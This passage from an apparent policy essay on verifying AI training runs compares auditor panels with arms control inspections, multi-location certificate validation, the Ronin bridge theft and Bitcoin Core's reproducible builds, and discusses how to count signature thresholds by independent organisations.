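A training record does not decay, and every auditor can have a complete, perfect copy, but all the copies are false if the developer invented the record. Recording what the chips are doing corresponds to taking the chemical sample, so auditors need to take part in the recording or have separate recordings, such as network traffic from one source and power use from another. Even the three clusters in Cankaya's sealed room depend on hashes from the same network tap.

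### What carries over to AI

Two groups at a research workshop in April 2026 used the same database of arms control treaties to study who should inspect AI. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 arrangements for checking compliance with treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Countries inspected each other in 95% of the arrangements under two-country treaties, while international bodies carried out the inspections in 47% of those under treaties among many countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international inspectorate for AI, partly because a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. However, Russia's response to the Salisbury findings suggests that a determined government will still dismiss them.

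In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) propose starting with agreements between two countries and direct government oversight of AI laboratories, while preparing an international body for later. They found that 13 of the arrangements in the database provide for challenge inspections, which investigate a suspected violation, and that nine of those assign the inspections to international bodies. Neither analysis can show which approach would work better, because the database records what countries agreed to rather than how often inspectors detected violations.

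Andersson Sundén and colleagues think the comparison with AI fails in three ways. A chemist can test a sample for sarin, which has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI also changes so quickly that inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures, whereas the chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work.

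Like Gujarat's repeat checks, separate laboratories are a better model for checking a declared computation than for judging safety practice.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compared 24 IAEA tools with possible equivalents for AI. A public database of news, research papers and company announcements seemed the most feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission, followed by voluntary reporting by developers. An itemised list of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the lists that nuclear plants submit, rated low for feasibility because it would need an international body with the power to demand it. But the hardware list would probably be the most useful of the three for detecting an undeclared training run, if inspectors could count the chips themselves.

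## Web certificates and the Ronin theft: agreement thresholds enforced by software

Officials can discuss what it means when two laboratories disagree about a chemical sample, but software that issues a web certificate or releases money needs an exact rule in advance. Certificate issuers and the Ronin blockchain both adopted such rules, and the number of approvals alone was a poor guide to how much protection either rule gave.

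### Checking who controls a domain

A web certificate links a domain name, such as a bank's, to a cryptographic key, so that a browser can confirm it has reached the bank's server. Someone with a false certificate who can intercept the bank's traffic could impersonate the bank and read its customers' passwords. Before issuing a certificate, the issuer therefore gives the applicant a random code to place on the website or in the domain's address records, then looks for the code there.

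The issuer often has to do this over an unprotected connection, because the site may not have a certificate yet. Networks use unsigned announcements to tell each other which addresses they can reach. If an attacker's network falsely announces the bank's addresses, some networks will send it the bank's traffic while others still reach the real server. An issuer that checks from one location in the affected part of the internet will find the attacker's code and issue the certificate. *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* (Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues, 2023) dates the first known real attacks of this kind to 2022, when thieves used them to steal millions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency.

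Let's Encrypt, a non-profit and the largest certificate issuer, began validating domains from several locations in February 2020. Aas, McCarney and Shoemaker believed it was the first issuer to do so at scale (*Multi-Perspective Validation Improves Domain Validation Security*, 2020). The check from its own data centre had to succeed, and so did at least two of three remote checks from Oregon, Ohio and Frankfurt.

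### The rules in 2026

Several remote checks are now compulsory. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that issuers and browser makers have agreed on, phased them in:

| From | Minimum remote locations | Other change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | 2 | Issuers had to run the checks but could ignore failures |
| 15 September 2025 | 2 | Issuers had to refuse a certificate if too many checks failed |
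| 15 March 2026 | 3 | The confirming locations had to lie in at least two world regions |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | None |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 | None |

One remote check is allowed to fail if the issuer uses two to five remote locations, and two if it uses six or more. The remote locations must be at least 500 km from each other and from the main one. The world regions are the areas served by the registries that distribute internet addresses.

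Under the September 2025 minimum, an attacker had to deceive the main check and one remote check. From 15 December 2026, the attacker will have to deceive at least four remote checks as well as the main one.

DigiCert, a commercial issuer, planned to use six remote locations from 1 December 2026. Four confirmations are enough with either five or six locations, so the sixth gives an attacker more ways to collect them. If an attacker has deceived the main check and has an independent 30% chance of deceiving each remote one, it gets the certificate 3.1% of the time with five locations and 7.0% with six. But if each remote check of an honest applicant independently fails 5% of the time, the sixth location cuts false refusals from 2.3% to 0.2%. Real checks are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the tradeoff. An issuer with six locations could avoid the loss of security by requiring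 five confirmations.

### How much protection the checks give

Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues, in *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt*, attacked domains they had registered for the purpose. In one test, the false route diverted requests from both of Let's Encrypt's own data centres and from the Frankfurt check, but the checks from Oregon and Ohio reached the real server, so Let's Encrypt refused the certificate. Remote checks detected up to 94% of the test attacks. The team could launch attacks from only a few places, so simulations cover a wider range of attacks.

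Cimaszewski and colleagues simulated attacks from 1,000 randomly chosen networks, using data on about a million certificates. They measured the share of networks from which an attacker could not get a false certificate for a given domain. For the median domain, this was 76% with one location and 88.6% with Let's Encrypt's two-of-three rule. They then tried other arrangements:

| Remote locations | Failures allowed | All with one cloud company | Added locations may use other cloud companies |
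|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 88.6% | – |
| 4 | 1 | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| 8 | 1 | 97.0% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 0 | 96.5% | – |
| 5 | 0 | 98.2% | 99.3% |

Requiring all three original locations to agree helped more than adding three locations with the same cloud company, which gave 95.8%. Cimaszewski and colleagues think this is partly because Frankfurt was the only remote location outside the United States. If only the Frankfurt check reached the real server, the two American checks could outvote it. A second European location would make such attacks harder. With the original three locations, the 2026 rule on regions would give Frankfurt a veto. A panel of training auditors could similarly require approval from the one member with a different source of evidence.

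These results depend on which attacks the simulation includes. With Let's Encrypt's arrangement, the median was 94.6% when attackers could divert only traffic to the website, but 75.6% when they could also divert the lookup of its address. A public register that helps networks reject some false announcements raised the lower figure to 88.6%. If the register covered every address, a single location would give 89.2%, about the same as Let's Encrypt's arrangement gives now with three remote locations, and that arrangement would give 99.6%.

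### Valid requests that fail

Birge-Lee and colleagues also examined 451 million checks that Let's Encrypt made over 20 days in September 2020. In 1.2% of them, the main check succeeded but at least one remote check failed. More than half of these differences came from address lookups, often because the owner's recent changes to the domain's records had not yet reached every server. Some websites also blocked remote checks as suspected attacks.

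Allowing one failure halved the share of certificates refused each day, to about 1%. Many applicants succeeded when they tried again, but 0.65% of the 36.8 million certificates in the data, or about 240,000, were still unsigned at the end because the locations disagreed. An issuer of this size cannot investigate every refusal by hand.

The current rules allow unlimited retries, but an issuer cannot combine confirmations from different attempts. Retries would be riskier in a training audit based on random samples. If auditors dismissed each mismatch as a hardware fault and drew a new sample, the developer could keep retrying until a sample missed the falsified part.

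### Distance as a measure of independence

The 500 km rule defines independence by distance, which anyone can check on a map. Distance suits this threat because a false route usually affects only part of the internet. But the choice of cloud company also matters. According to Cimaszewski and colleagues, two Amazon data centres share on average 34% of the networks they connect to directly, while an Amazon and a Google data centre share 10%. The rules still allow an issuer to use one cloud company for every remote location.

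A measurable rule can still be ambiguous. Bonjean (2026), in *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC*, asked whether the regional rule referred to the servers' physical location or to the registry that had supplied their addresses. One participant remembered that the forum had meant the addresses. Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt replied that it had meant geography, and had used the registries' regions to avoid defining a continent. Birge-Lee agreed with Gable, because traffic follows the equipment's physical location more closely than any administrative record.

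The rules also forbid remote locations from reusing each other's results or sharing stored address lookups, since one false entry could then corrupt all of their checks.

Checking from distant locations does not protect against a bug in software that all the locations or several issuers use. According to Wayne (2026), in *EJBCA*, the issuer SSL.com revoked 1.7 million certificates within 24 hours in April 2026. A second issuer, HARICA, reported the same fault. Both used Keyfactor's EJBCA program. Keyfactor explains that enough remote checks had succeeded to meet the threshold, but the program had not run the compulsory main check. SSL.com's *Compliance Update* (2026) reports no sign of an incorrect validation, so the harm seems to have been a breach of the rules and having to replace the certificates. If a joint training certificate requires approval from particular auditors, the software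 that issues it must confirm that those auditors signed, as well as count the signatures.

The remote checks also don't protect against a dishonest issuer, because one organisation controls them all. Their threshold is the number of locations that must agree, whereas a threshold for training auditors is supposed to be the number of organisations that must agree.

### Ronin: five signatures, one organisation

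Ronin is the blockchain behind the game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, which released a withdrawal when five of nine validators had signed it. Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of the validators. Axie DAO, an organisation linked to the game, ran a fifth validator.

In November 2021 Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf, to help with heavy traffic. Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) says the arrangement ended in December but nobody revoked the permission. Sky Mavis could therefore still produce all five signatures, and so could an attacker who gained control of its systems.

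On 23 March 2022 an attacker withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a digital dollar in two transactions. Fortune (2022) put the loss at about $622 million. Because Sky Mavis had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals, it discovered the theft only six days later, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a hacking organisation based in North Korea.

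Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network. A higher threshold could have delayed valid withdrawals. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight of nine and replaced its own validators. By the end of April there were 11 validators, and it aimed to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. Sky Mavis also said the rebuilt bridge would require human approval for withdrawals as large as the stolen ones.

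### Counting organisations instead of signatures

The nominal threshold is the number of signatures a rule requires. The effective threshold is the smallest number of organisations that must fail before someone can obtain those signatures. One can find it by counting the keys each organisation can use, including keys that belong to others, and adding the largest counts until they reach the nominal threshold.

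If every validator that Sky Mavis did not run belonged to a separate organisation, the figures for Ronin are:

| Arrangement | Signatures needed | Keys Sky Mavis could use | Organisations that must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine separate validators | 5 of 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Sky Mavis runs four | 5 of 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Axie DAO's permission is also in force | 5 of 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Higher threshold, permission still in force | 8 of 9 | 5 | 4 |
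| Higher threshold, permission revoked | 8 of 9 | 4 | 5 |

The nominal threshold was five in each of the first three rows, but the effective threshold fell to one. The higher threshold would have helped even with the old permission in force. But it also let Sky Mavis block any withdrawal by refusing to sign, because there were only five other signatures.

Sky Mavis described the small number of validators as the root cause. That seems only partly right, because if nine separate organisations had run the nine validators, the attacker would have had to compromise five organisations. Adding validators raises the effective threshold only if the new ones belong to organisations that do not already hold keys.

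The same thing could happen to a panel of training auditors without any change to its rules. An understaffed auditor might let another firm run its replays or give a contractor permission to sign. The panel's organisers would need to recalculate the effective threshold regularly, counting everyone who can produce a signature.

### Bitcoin Core: several people build the same program

Replaying a training run is similar to reproducing a software build. Developers write a program as source code, and a compiler turns it into the file that people run. Someone who controls the computer that makes this file could add instructions that are not in the published source. Compiling the source again may not show whether this happened, because timestamps, file order or a different compiler version can also change the file. A reproducible build holds these details constant so that everyone gets exactly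 the same file, just as exact replay gives every auditor the same weights.

Bitcoin Core, the most widely used software for running the Bitcoin network, uses this method for its releases. Several contributors each compile the release on their own computers, using a system called Guix to recreate the same tools. They then hash the finished files and publish signed lists of the hashes. A user can check a downloaded file against those lists. The project's checking script requires three good signatures by default, but users can choose a higher number and decide which signers to trust.

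Users can therefore set their own thresholds instead of relying on a single certificate with one threshold for everyone. A person protecting a large sum can demand ten signatures, while someone testing the software can accept three. Training auditors could likewise publish their signed findings separately and let each regulator or customer set its own threshold. Regulators and customers would then have to judge which auditors were independent.

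As in Verde, one honest party can expose a false result without winning a vote. If one builder gets a different file, the others can compare the two files byte by byte and look for the cause. This works only if that builder's tools are sound and someone investigates the mismatch.

Matching files are strong evidence that the release was built from the published source with the declared tools, but they do not show that the source is safe. In September 2018, Bitcoin Core's developers disclosed a bug that could have let someone create extra bitcoins. The bug had been in releases since 2017, and contributors had signed matching builds of them. They had all correctly compiled the same flawed source, just as an OVIG committee would correctly replay training on harmful data.

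The tools can also be at fault. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler could insert a hidden backdoor into the programs it compiled, including later versions of itself, without leaving a trace in their source code. If every builder started with that compiler, their files would match and all contain the backdoor. Guix reduces this danger by building most of its tools from source, starting from a small set of existing programs, but builders must still trust that starting set.

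A signature also does not prove that the signer compiled anything. Once the first builder posts the hashes, a later contributor could copy and sign them, as Bittensor's validators copied each other's scores. Unlike with frontier training, a user who doubts the signatures can repeat the whole build, because Bitcoin Core's source is public and an ordinary computer can compile it.
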